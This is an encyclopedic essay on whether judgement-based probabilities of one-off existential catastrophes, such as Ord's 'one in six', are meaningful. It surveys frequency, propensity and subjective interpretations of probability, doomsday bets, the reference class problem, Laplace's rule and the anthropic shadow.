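# Whether Unmodeled Subjective Probabilities of One-Off Existential Catastrophes Are Meaningful

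## What are these numbers, and what is the dispute about them?

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or another event that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Commonly discussed causes include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. No such catastrophe has happened, but since the 1990s several philosophers and scientists have published a probability that one will, usually within a century or so. The best known is the "one in six" that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Most of these figures rest on the writer's overall judgement and were not calculated from the evidence. Writers disagree about whether such a number means anything and, if it does, whether anyone should use it.

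The term "existential catastrophe" is narrower than "disaster". Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord, in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, spoke of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, in which he includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Permanence matters more than the death toll in both definitions. Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because humanity could eventually recover from either.

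Estimates can fall steeply as the catastrophe becomes more severe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported median estimates from participants at a conference in Oxford. These were a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people before 2100, a 10% chance that they would kill at least a billion, and a 1% chance that they would cause human extinction.

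### The best-known figures

A headline estimate is a single published figure for the chance of existential catastrophe over a long period. The philosopher John Leslie published two in one year. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) reviewed dangers ranging from nuclear war to ozone loss and began with a "guesstimate" of a 5% chance of extinction within five centuries. He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which holds that people should hesitate to believe they are among the very earliest humans who will ever live, and should therefore give more weight to the idea that humanity ends soon. His book of the same year was more optimistic than the 40% figure. In a review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell quoted Leslie as inclined to put the chance of survival over the same period at "perhaps as high as 70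 per cent".

The cosmologist Martin Rees is often cited for even odds of existential catastrophe, but Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot* quotes him as writing that the odds are "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation survives the century. A collapse from which people later recovered would end our present civilisation without being an existential catastrophe. The subtitle of Rees's *Our Final Century*, "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", makes the two easy to confuse.

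| Author | Year | Figure | Period | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | 40% for extinction (article); 30% or more (book) | 500 years | For the article: a "guesstimate" from a list of dangers, raised by the doomsday argument |
| Bostrom | 2002 | At least 25% for existential disaster | None given with the figure | "Subjective opinion" after weighing several lines of argument |
| Rees | 2003 | 50% or more for the end of present civilisation | To 2100 | Judgement about the dangers of new technology |
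| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 19% for extinction | To 2100 | Median of an informal survey at a conference |
| Ord | 2020 | One in six for existential catastrophe | 100 years | Personal estimate after a book-length review of the risks |

The rows are hard to compare. Leslie's 40% is more than twice Ord's one in six, but it covers five centuries. If the risk were the same in each century, 40% overall would be a little under 10% per century, which is lower than Ord's figure. Bostrom's 25% has no stated period, so nobody can convert it to a risk per century. The Oxford figure has other problems. Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians, though they noted that some blanks might have meant zero, and they did not state how many people took part. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

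Researchers have since gathered many more such numbers. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compiled a database for *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...* (2020), their survey of how people in the field arrive at estimates. Michael Aird later enlarged the database. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge hosts a guide to both versions, *Databases of existential risk estimates*, which warns researchers not to "blindly repeat these estimates as facts".

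Ord attached similar warnings to his own table, which gives a total of one in six and a figure for each hazard. He put the risk from AI that does not share human values at about 1 in 10 over the century, nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and naturally arising pandemics at about 1 in 10,000. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) reproduces the caveats. "Don't take these numbers to be completely objective," Ord wrote. He also told readers not to treat them as precise, and said their purpose was "to show the right order of magnitude". In the caption he added that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

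The two caveats mean much the same thing, because an order of magnitude is a power of ten, and a number stays nearest to the same power of ten if it moves by a factor of up to about 3.2 (the square root of ten) either way. Applying a factor of three to the total gives a range from one in eighteen to one in two. That range is wide, but Aird thought it surprisingly narrow for the subject. He suspected that doubt about the order of magnitude might remain appropriate even after years of research. He also noticed that the possible error is asymmetric. A risk that Ord puts at 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower, but it cannot be a hundred times higher.

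### Counting, calculating and judging

Much of the dispute is about how people arrive at a probability. One way is to count past cases. A motor insurer, for example, looks at past accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the customer's city. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases to which the insurer compares the new one. If 4 in every 100 of them had an accident last year, the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred within the class, is 4%. The base rate would be different if the insurer compared the customer only with drivers under 25, and no rule determines which class is right.

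Another way is to calculate a probability from a model, which is a description of how the thing works. Someone who holds 5 of the 200 tickets in a raffle has a 2.5% chance of winning the prize, and can work that out without records of earlier raffles.

Other probabilities come from judgement. A manager who has just interviewed a candidate might think it 80% likely that he will take the job. She weighs his remarks about salary, his questions about the office, and perhaps a pause before he answered, all without a formula. Her 80% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences describe what people have reason to believe given what they know, so people can have reason to give some credence to an event that is physically impossible. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which some people worried would ignite the atmosphere. This later turned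 out to be physically impossible, but he counts it as a real risk for people at the time because they could not yet rule it out.

An unmodeled estimate of existential catastrophe is a credence of the manager's type. It can be based on evidence even though it doesn't come from a model. Leslie insisted that his 5% "was not pulled out of thin air", and he supported it with a long list of dangers. But he did not explain how he got from the list to 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

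Astronomers can supply that step for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger bodies should hit the Earth. Bostrom cites an estimate that an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits about once in half a million years, which makes 1 in 5,000 per century. He thinks extinction would probably take a larger, and therefore rarer, asteroid. A sceptic can object to a particular step in this reasoning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of forecasts about AI, treat the asteroid case as an exception in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that this method works only because an asteroid strike is purely physical.

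Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that judgement is an independent way of reaching a probability. They think a judged probability must still rest on past cases or a theory, and that calling it subjective merely spares the forecaster from having to explain it. This is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate. If they are right, an unmodeled estimate has no basis when there are no past cases and no theory. Their opponents have to show that people can usefully weigh scattered and indirect evidence even when they cannot write down how they did it.

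People often trust unexplained judgement from someone with a good record. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on about one in ten of the days for which a weather forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, she is well calibrated at that level. The test needs many forecasts, because the weather on a single day would not show whether her 10% was right.

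### What critics and defenders say

Critics make four objections. The oldest is that the numbers are not based on a model. In 1996 Bracewell complained that Leslie could have combined the separate risks as an actuary would, but ended by "telling us merely what he feels inclined to say". The second is that there is no reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about AI, on the grounds that extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for us to estimate a rate from earlier cases. They also argue that nobody has a relevant track record, since skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting human extinction. The fourth objection is false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. Journalists make this objection most often. The bluntest version is Shendruk's (2026), which calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop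 trusting the extinction math*.

Some critics accept the numbers for some purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, and they allow that companies may find the forecasts helpful. They object to governments using the forecasts to justify imposing burdens on people.

Defenders reply that numbers are clearer than words, and they can draw on the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recounts how Tetlock found many experts too vague to be held to account. For example, a warning that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" gives no date and does not define a crisis. Defenders also reply that a number is open to challenge. Aird welcomed Ord's table partly because it lets readers see more easily where they agree or disagree with him.

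The remaining defence is that numbers help people decide what to work on. Bostrom argued that even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention, given the stakes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers relays a more quantitative version in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. But this result depends on the 0.1% figure, which needs support as much as any figure in the table above.

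### The argument in 2026

Specialists had long argued about this before the dispute reached the general press on 8 September 2026. That day Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, posted on X that AI could wipe out humanity and estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade". McGreevy (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that Hubinger was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of recklessness. Hubinger also said that current risks were low, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, so his figure concerned future AI systems.

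Critics responded within days. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, objected to hunches presented as statistics; "P(doom)" is industry shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He also pointed out that Hubinger had once put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That figure is compatible with Hubinger's later "more than 10%", which sets only a minimum and covers only the death of everyone within ten years.

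Estimates also change when people repeat them. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post correctly, but a few lines later changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

Some people who give these figures agree with much of the criticism. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told CNN in August 2026 that he put the risk at 10% to 20%. Scribner reports that he said in the same interview that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

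## Can an event that happens at most once have a probability?

If a probability is a frequency, a single event does not have one, and "one in six this century" is meaningless rather than doubtful. The logician John Venn held this frequency view in the nineteenth century, concluding from the proportions of boys and girls among births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The mathematician Richard von Mises later wrote that the probability of death of a single person "has no meaning at all for us". Alan Hájek quotes both in *Interpretations of Probability*, his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

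The motor insurer's 4% shows why they thought so, because it describes a group of drivers. Any one driver either has an accident this year or does not, so the frequency in a group containing only him is 0 or 1. The same is true of the twenty-first century. Anyone who groups it with other centuries has to defend that choice of group, which is the reference class problem. Nobody can wait for more data either. Beard, Rowe and Fox quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that experiments cannot verify apocalyptic claims, "at least not more than once".

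The frequency view has consequences that are hard to accept, though. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three, and even". Ord repeats the remark in his book, and a blog post critical of him, *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, also discusses it. The crisis happened once and ended without a nuclear war. On Venn's view, Kennedy either said nothing or was wrong, because the frequency of war in a group of one peaceful crisis is zero. Most people would think that he said something important and that the peaceful outcome did not refute it. Hájek similarly points out that Venn would have to deny that a coin nobody ever tosses has any probability of landing heads, even though a coin nobody measures still has a diameter.

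Von Mises avoided some of these problems by defining a probability as the value that a frequency approaches in an infinite sequence of trials. But as Hájek points out, "probability of death" then has no meaning for any finite number of people, even a million. This definition would rule out a car insurer's probabilities as well as Ord's, so a critic who wants to reject headline estimates but accept the insurer's needs a different argument.

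### Tendencies and beliefs

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted single events to have probabilities because physicists assign probabilities to them. A particular radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years, even though it can decay only once. In 1957 Popper proposed that this number describes a propensity, a physical tendency of the experimental set-up. He still defined the propensity by the frequency that endless repetitions of the set-up would produce, which makes sense for radium atoms but hardly for the twenty-first century. Ronald Giere dropped frequencies from the definition in 1973, and Popper himself eventually came to treat propensities as "properties of the whole physical situation". On that view, the world as it stands could have a one-in-six tendency towards existential catastrophe. But nobody could check whether it does, and Donald Gillies, another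 philosopher of probability, dismisses propensities of this kind as "metaphysical rather than scientific".

Propensities are also the wrong quantity for most discussions of existential risk. The first atomic bomb had no propensity to ignite the atmosphere, but the people who worried about that danger still needed a number for how strongly to believe in it.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out how to define a probability for a one-off event in the 1920s and 1930s. They took a probability to be a credence and measured it by betting. In de Finetti's version, a person's probability for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If her price for a ticket on rain tomorrow is 30 cents, her credence is 30%. The definition does not require the event to be repeatable.

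The subjective interpretation of probability does limit which numbers a person can hold together. Suppose Anna thinks that Brazil and Argentina each have a 20% chance of winning the World Cup, but gives only a 30% chance that one of the two will win. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three trades on tickets that each pay $100 if they win. He sells her a ticket on Brazil for $20 and a ticket on Argentina for $20. He then buys from her, for $30, a ticket that pays if either team wins. Anna has now spent $10 more than she has received, and she will lose that $10 whichever team wins. If Brazil or Argentina wins, she collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on another. If any other team wins, no ticket pays.

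Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Each trade is fair by Anna's own numbers, but together they guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains the general case. Anna can avoid the loss by making her credences obey the rules of probability, for instance by raising the 30% to 40%. Credences that obey those rules are called coherent, and John Kemeny proved in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person who holds them. The same rules apply to tables of existential risks, so a writer who gives 10% to extinction by AI and 5% to extinction by anything else must give 15% to extinction overall.

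But coherence is a weak demand. Hájek notes that a person could be certain that a particular English sentence rules the universe and still be coherent. Someone who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six and someone who puts it at one in a million can both be coherent, and no bookmaker can exploit either of them.

In most subjects, people who start with very different credences move closer together as evidence arrives, so their starting points come to matter less. Suppose two people give 1% and 50% to some claim, and then both learn a fact that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The standard rule for revising credences moves them to 2% and 67%. After ten independent facts of that strength, they are at 91% and 99.9%, and their starting points hardly matter. As Beard, Rowe and Fox point out, evidence about existential risk is so sparse that starting points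 matter far more than they do elsewhere in science.

### Bets that nobody could collect

Extinction is also a problem for the betting definition, because the winner would not be alive to collect. At the time of a solar eclipse over Britain in August 1999, a man placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Even a person who is certain that the world will end has no reason to pay a penny for such a bet, so we cannot infer her credence from the price she would pay.

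The economist Garett Jones suggested a fix in 2012, which *Betting on bad futures* explains with an example. Alice believes that the world will end in about a year, and Bob does not. Bob pays Alice today. If she is right, she has had a year to enjoy the money, and if she is wrong, she repays him more than he gave her.

Another economist, Bryan Caplan (2017), made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. He wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI they control.

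Let p be the probability that AI ends the world by the bet's deadline. Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and repays $200 with probability 1 − p, so he breaks even on average when 100 = 200 × (1 − p), or p = 50%. On these terms, he should want the bet if his credence is above 50%, and Caplan should want it if his own is below 50%.

But this leaves out the thirteen years between the two payments. The $200 is adjusted for inflation, but $100 in 2017 is still worth more than the same buying power in 2030, because its owner can invest it. If savings earn r a year above inflation, the $100 grows to 100 × (1 + r)^13, and the break-even probability becomes 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

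| Yearly return above inflation | Break-even probability of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

At a real interest rate of 4%, the bet implies a probability of catastrophe of one in six, which happens to match Ord's estimate. At 5.5%, $100 would double over the same period anyway, so the terms need not reflect any chance that the world will end. Caplan described the bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. An outsider cannot tell whether the person who takes the money now fears the end of the world or is just impatient.

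The possibility of an ordinary loan makes the bet even harder to interpret. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at 4% above inflation, he would owe about $167 in 2030 instead of $200, and in either case he would owe nothing if the world ended. The loan would have been the better deal however likely he thought doom was. So someone who takes the bet either cannot get such a loan or wants something besides the money. Yudkowsky had at least one other motive, though a playful one. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world.

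A shorter bet is easier to interpret. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500 at the same deadline, again adjusted for inflation. The deadline was by then less than four years away. Over four years at 5.5%, the break-even probability is still 38%. If Colburn had no fear of AI, he would have to discount the future at about 19% a year for the bet to make financial sense to him.

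Caplan added that people who took such fears seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. This argument has some force against a person who expects the end by 2030, but almost none against Ord. His one in six over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.18% a year, so the chance of never having to repay lowers the effective interest rate on a loan by only about 0.18 percentage points, and nobody would borrow more because of that. For headline estimates, then, the repair works in principle but gives an observer almost nothing to measure.

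### Comparing a catastrophe with an urn

Another repair removes the payment, so the method doesn't depend on interest rates or on anyone surviving to collect a prize. A person imagines an urn of 100 balls, some of them red, and asks herself whether she is more confident that an existential catastrophe will happen this century or that a ball drawn blindly from the urn will be red. She then adjusts the number of red balls until she is equally confident of both. If that number is 17, her credence is 17%, about the same as Ord's.

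The comparison can also take the form of a choice with high stakes, which addresses a sceptic's possible objection that people risk nothing by saying which of two things they are more confident of. For example, a machine might be set to destroy humanity if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red, and a person might be able to either disable the machine or remove every other existential risk this century, but not both. If she would disable it when the urn holds 30 red balls and leave it running when the urn holds 5, she is treating the other risks as somewhere between 5% and 30%. Her choice doesn't depend on how bad she thinks extinction would be, because either option leaves some risk of it. Some people will be unable to choose for a wide range of numbers of red balls, and a range of probabilities may describe their confidence better than a single one.

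The urn comparison explains what a person means by 17%, but it gives her no grounds for choosing that number. She could make the same comparison for a subject she had never thought about.

### Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander responds to the frequency objection in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He too starts with an urn, of 400 white balls and 600 black ones. Anyone who doubts that the probability of white is 40% can draw 100 balls and will get about 40 white. In contrast, a 45% chance that people will land on Mars before 2050 seems to have no basis.

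Alexander's best argument supposes that Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, gives Joe Biden a 17% chance of being impeached. This is a single event, but the number 17 has properties that 38 does not. The team is well calibrated, and would be less well calibrated if it changed its figures at random. Other good forecasters would independently arrive at something close to 17%. The team's figure goes up when news makes impeachment more likely. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks a number with all these properties is simply the chance of the event. He suggests that anyone with a metaphysical objection to the word "probability" say "shmrobability" instead, and use it in exactly the same way.

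This argument is convincing about impeachment, and that is enough to refute the claim that a probability for a one-off event must be meaningless. Alexander then says that his shmrobability of AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%, but the argument is weaker here. The forecasters' 17% has its useful properties because they have answered many questions whose outcomes are now known. Nobody has shown that the 20% has those properties. It can change with news about AI, but no one knows whether it changes by the right amount, and no trader has made money by relying on it.

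Alexander also answers people who think that anyone who names a number is claiming to know a lot. Someone could give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and for a completely unknown process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The speaker knows very different amounts in the three cases, and a probability isn't meant to convey how much. Ordinary words don't convey it either. Alexander would say "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, because dozens of excellent studies support that answer, and "no" if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, because it would be weird if it did.

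Alexander is less convincing when he says that a person with no knowledge at all of whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. Hájek describes a well-known puzzle that shows the difficulty. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we treat all lengths alike, the probability that the next cube has a side of less than half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of less than a quarter of a square foot, so if we treat all areas alike, the probability is 1/4. If we treat all volumes alike, it is 1/8. In the same way, treating "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't" alike gives 50%, but splitting the second possibility in two and treating all three alike gives 33%. The puzzle does not arise for Alexander's unknown process because someone labelled its outcomes arbitrarily, and nobody labelled extinction and survival that way. Still, his case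 does not depend on the 50%. He agrees that nobody is so ignorant, since we all know that most technologies do not destroy the world.

### Probabilities as predictions of a method

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives up the search for true probabilities and treats every probability as the output of a prediction method. Someone picks out only a few features of the situation, then applies a rule that turns them into a number. Weather services, for example, measure temperature and air pressure and enter them into a computer model. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they had looked up how often women with her gene mutation develop it. Even the odds at roulette depend on the method. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that made better predictions than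 the usual assumption that every number is equally likely, and they used it in casinos.

Höltgen allows that human forecasters are, at least approximately, prediction methods, since they too attend to some facts and ignore others. If he is right, an unmodeled estimate is the same kind of thing as a weather forecast or the odds on a die, and we can ask how well the method behind each one predicts.

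He answers that question with a broad definition of calibration. Predictions for a set of events are calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen, even if the events don't resemble each other. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a coup, 20% to a strike, 30% to a merger and 40% to a drought. Her predictions add up to 1, so they are calibrated if exactly one of the events happens. On this definition, an event doesn't have to be repeatable to have a useful probability, which contradicts the central claim of the frequency objection.

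Ramsey had a similar idea about single beliefs. He imagined a man who always infers from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome, and asked what credence in that conclusion would be best for him. His answer was the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Frequencies can therefore test credences, even though they failed as a definition of probability.

Extinction is a hard case for this test. Höltgen proves that someone who acts on predictions can correctly foresee her total gains and losses if the predictions are calibrated within each group of events that matter equally to her. Rainy days form such a group for a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. No one could observe a group of events that matter as much as extinction, and a single prediction of 17% can't match an outcome that is either 0 or 1. Höltgen discusses people who face only a few grave decisions,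 such as how to treat breast cancer, and thinks calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for. But he also argues that good calibration in the past gives some reason, however small, to believe a single new prediction. His argument assumes that the new case belongs with the old ones, which critics of headline estimates deny.

### Three senses of "meaningful"

People who ask whether a headline estimate is meaningful may be asking whether it has definite content, whether evidence could count for or against it, or whether it deserves trust. An estimate can meet one of these criteria but not another.

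An estimate has definite content if it is clear what event it concerns, what period it covers, and how holding that credence differs from holding another. Ord's estimate of one in six meets these conditions. He defines existential catastrophe and gives a period, and the urn shows how a credence of one in six differs from one of one in sixty. Bostrom's "at least 25%" is less definite because it gives no period.

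An estimate is answerable to evidence only if it changes by a sensible amount when relevant facts come to light. If astronomers found a ten-kilometre asteroid on course for the Earth, anyone's estimate of the risk from asteroids should jump. Coherence alone does not guarantee this, as the person who believes in the ruling sentence shows. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that we can ask how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence without asking about frequencies, physical chances or anybody's actual opinion. Detectives seem to do this when they consider how strongly the evidence points to each suspect. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that estimates of AI risk respond well to evidence, because they think so little evidence bears on the question that forecasts mostly reflect the opinions people started with.

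Trusting an estimate also requires a reason to expect it to be roughly right, and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny that we have one for extinction by AI. They largely agree with Alexander that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, so they grant that the estimates have content. Their objection is empirical. They argue that the existing estimates are unreliable and that nobody has justified them, though in theory this could change. They ask readers to imagine that the two of them put the chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years at 80%. Readers would understand this forecast but wouldn't take it seriously without seeing the evidence.

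## Is there a reference class for something that has never happened?

People who ask for the evidence behind a probability often want a base rate, which requires choosing a reference class. Venn saw that this choice is not obvious, because every person has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Suppose John Smith is a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and we want the probability that he will live to 61. We could look at how many fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, or how many people with tuberculosis do, and we would get different answers. Narrowing the class to people exactly like Smith doesn't help, because the class would then contain only Smith.

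Hans Reichenbach, who also equated probability with frequency, discussed this in 1949 as the problem of the reference class. He advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. But we might have good figures for Englishmen of fifty and for people with tuberculosis, and none for fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, in which case his advice doesn't tell us which class to use. The advice helps even less with existential catastrophe. The narrowest class for this century might be "centuries in which people have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses", which has at most two members, the twentieth century and the unfinished twenty-first.

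Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects people who treat probabilities as credences as well as those who treat them as frequencies. If he is right, defenders of headline estimates can't avoid it by saying that "one in six" is a credence. He described two problems. The first, a metaphysical one, is that Smith seems to have no single probability of reaching 61, because the number depends on how we describe him. The second, an epistemic one, is that Smith still has to decide which number to rely on when he plans his retirement. Believers in propensities face both, because a tendency depends on how we describe the set-up that has it. So do people who assign equal probability to every possibility, as the puzzle of the cube factory showed.

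A follower of de Finetti can avoid the metaphysical problem, because for him a probability is just a betting price. Hájek objects that this leaves unclear why anyone should be guided by that price. If the bettor wants his prices to reflect how often things happen, he has to choose a class. Hájek instead treats every probability as conditional. Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is English and fifty, and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no unconditional probability of reaching it. Hájek concedes that this solves only the metaphysical problem. Calling Ord's one in six a credence doesn't solve the epistemic problem either, because Ord still had to decide which past cases to learn from.

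Höltgen denies that there is a real problem here. He thinks people should pick whichever prediction method works well on the events they care about. An insurer can predict accidents by city and by age, then use the year's claims to see which method did better. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly argues that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions at once, but that statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case. Human extinction is an individual case, and nobody will be able to compare methods after it happens.

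### Laplace's rule and the starting date

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past record, even if the event has never happened. Suppose the event has the same unknown chance p every year, and before looking at the record we treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n years without the event is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + m years without it is 1/(n + m + 1). If n years have passed without the event, the chance that the next m will too is the ratio of the second probability to the first, or (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the event happens within the next m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

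There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100, so m is 74. The number of past human extinctions is zero whichever date we count from, but n depends on that date.

| Start of the count | Years without extinction (n) | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of our species | 200,000 | 0.04% |
| Beginning of farming | About 12,000 | 0.6% |
| James Watt's steam engine, 1769 | 257 | 22% |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 47% |
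| Today | 0 | 99% |

Counting from 1945 instead of from the origin of our species raises the answer about 1,300-fold, though the arithmetic is correct in both cases. Starting with the first humans means assuming that the danger is the same now as it was in the Stone Age, which is reasonable for supervolcanoes but not for nuclear war. We can avoid that assumption by starting in 1945, but then we have so few years of data that the answer depends heavily on Laplace's treatment of p. He treats all values of p as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of extinction in the first year, before any evidence. That is why the rule gives 99% for a danger that begins today.

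Statisticians often start from a different assumption, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. It lowers the 47% to about 28% and the 0.04% to about 0.02%. This roughly halves the answers, while changing the starting date can multiply them by more than a thousand.

Humanity's survival over the 81 years since 1945 rules out very few estimates of extinction risk. If the risk had been 2.8% in each of those years, humanity would still have had a 10% chance of surviving until now. The same annual risk from now on would mean an 88% chance of extinction by 2100. Ord's estimate of one in six and an estimate a thousand times lower are both compatible with the record so far.

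### Humanity's survival so far

The longer record is much more informative if we use it only for natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assumed a constant extinction rate μ, which makes the probability of surviving for t years e^(−μt). They then calculated how likely humans would have been to last 200,000 years at different rates. The chance would have been 10% if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, and one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the natural risk is probably below the first rate, about 0.1% per century, and almost certainly below the second, about 0.7% per century.

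Even here they had to choose a class, because "humanity" can begin at several dates. A fossil from Morocco may put the origin of our species 315,000 years ago, which would lower the annual figure from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 137,000. If we count the genus *Homo*, about two million years old, it falls to 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. But unlike the dates in the table above, these all lead to the same practical conclusion, that natural extinction this century is very unlikely.

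Other mammals provide a check. Biologists often assume a background rate of one extinction per million species per year, which would give any one species a 0.01% risk of extinction per century. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, found evidence for a substantially lower rate. The estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected for mammals run from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a risk to each species of about 1 in 430,000 to 1 in 5,600 per century. Humans should be safer than typical mammals because we live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and are very numerous. But our closest relatives did worse than most mammals. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years according to the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in it. Our ancestors probably drove some of those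 species to extinction.

These classes all point to a natural risk well under 1% per century, and Ord's 1 in 10,000 for naturally arising pandemics fits them. His total of one in six is far higher, so it has to come almost entirely from dangers that people have created. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bounds do not cover such dangers, because they apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Modern conditions can also make a natural danger worse, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have killed only a local population. The bounds are still of some use in such cases. Anyone who thinks natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think modern life has made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

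### The anthropic shadow

One objection to this use of the record is that nobody could have observed a different one. If humans had died out 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to examine the record. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people who rely on past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy all observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no survivor can observe.

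They gave an example with supervolcanoes. Suppose that in each period a planet has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption in a given period, and life survives on 50 of those. Together with the 500 that had no eruption, that leaves 550 planets with life. Only 50 of them, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their record, while the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

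Max Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier made a more extreme argument. They wrote that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to appear, we cannot use the Earth's survival for that long to reject even the idea that something typically sterilises our cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years.

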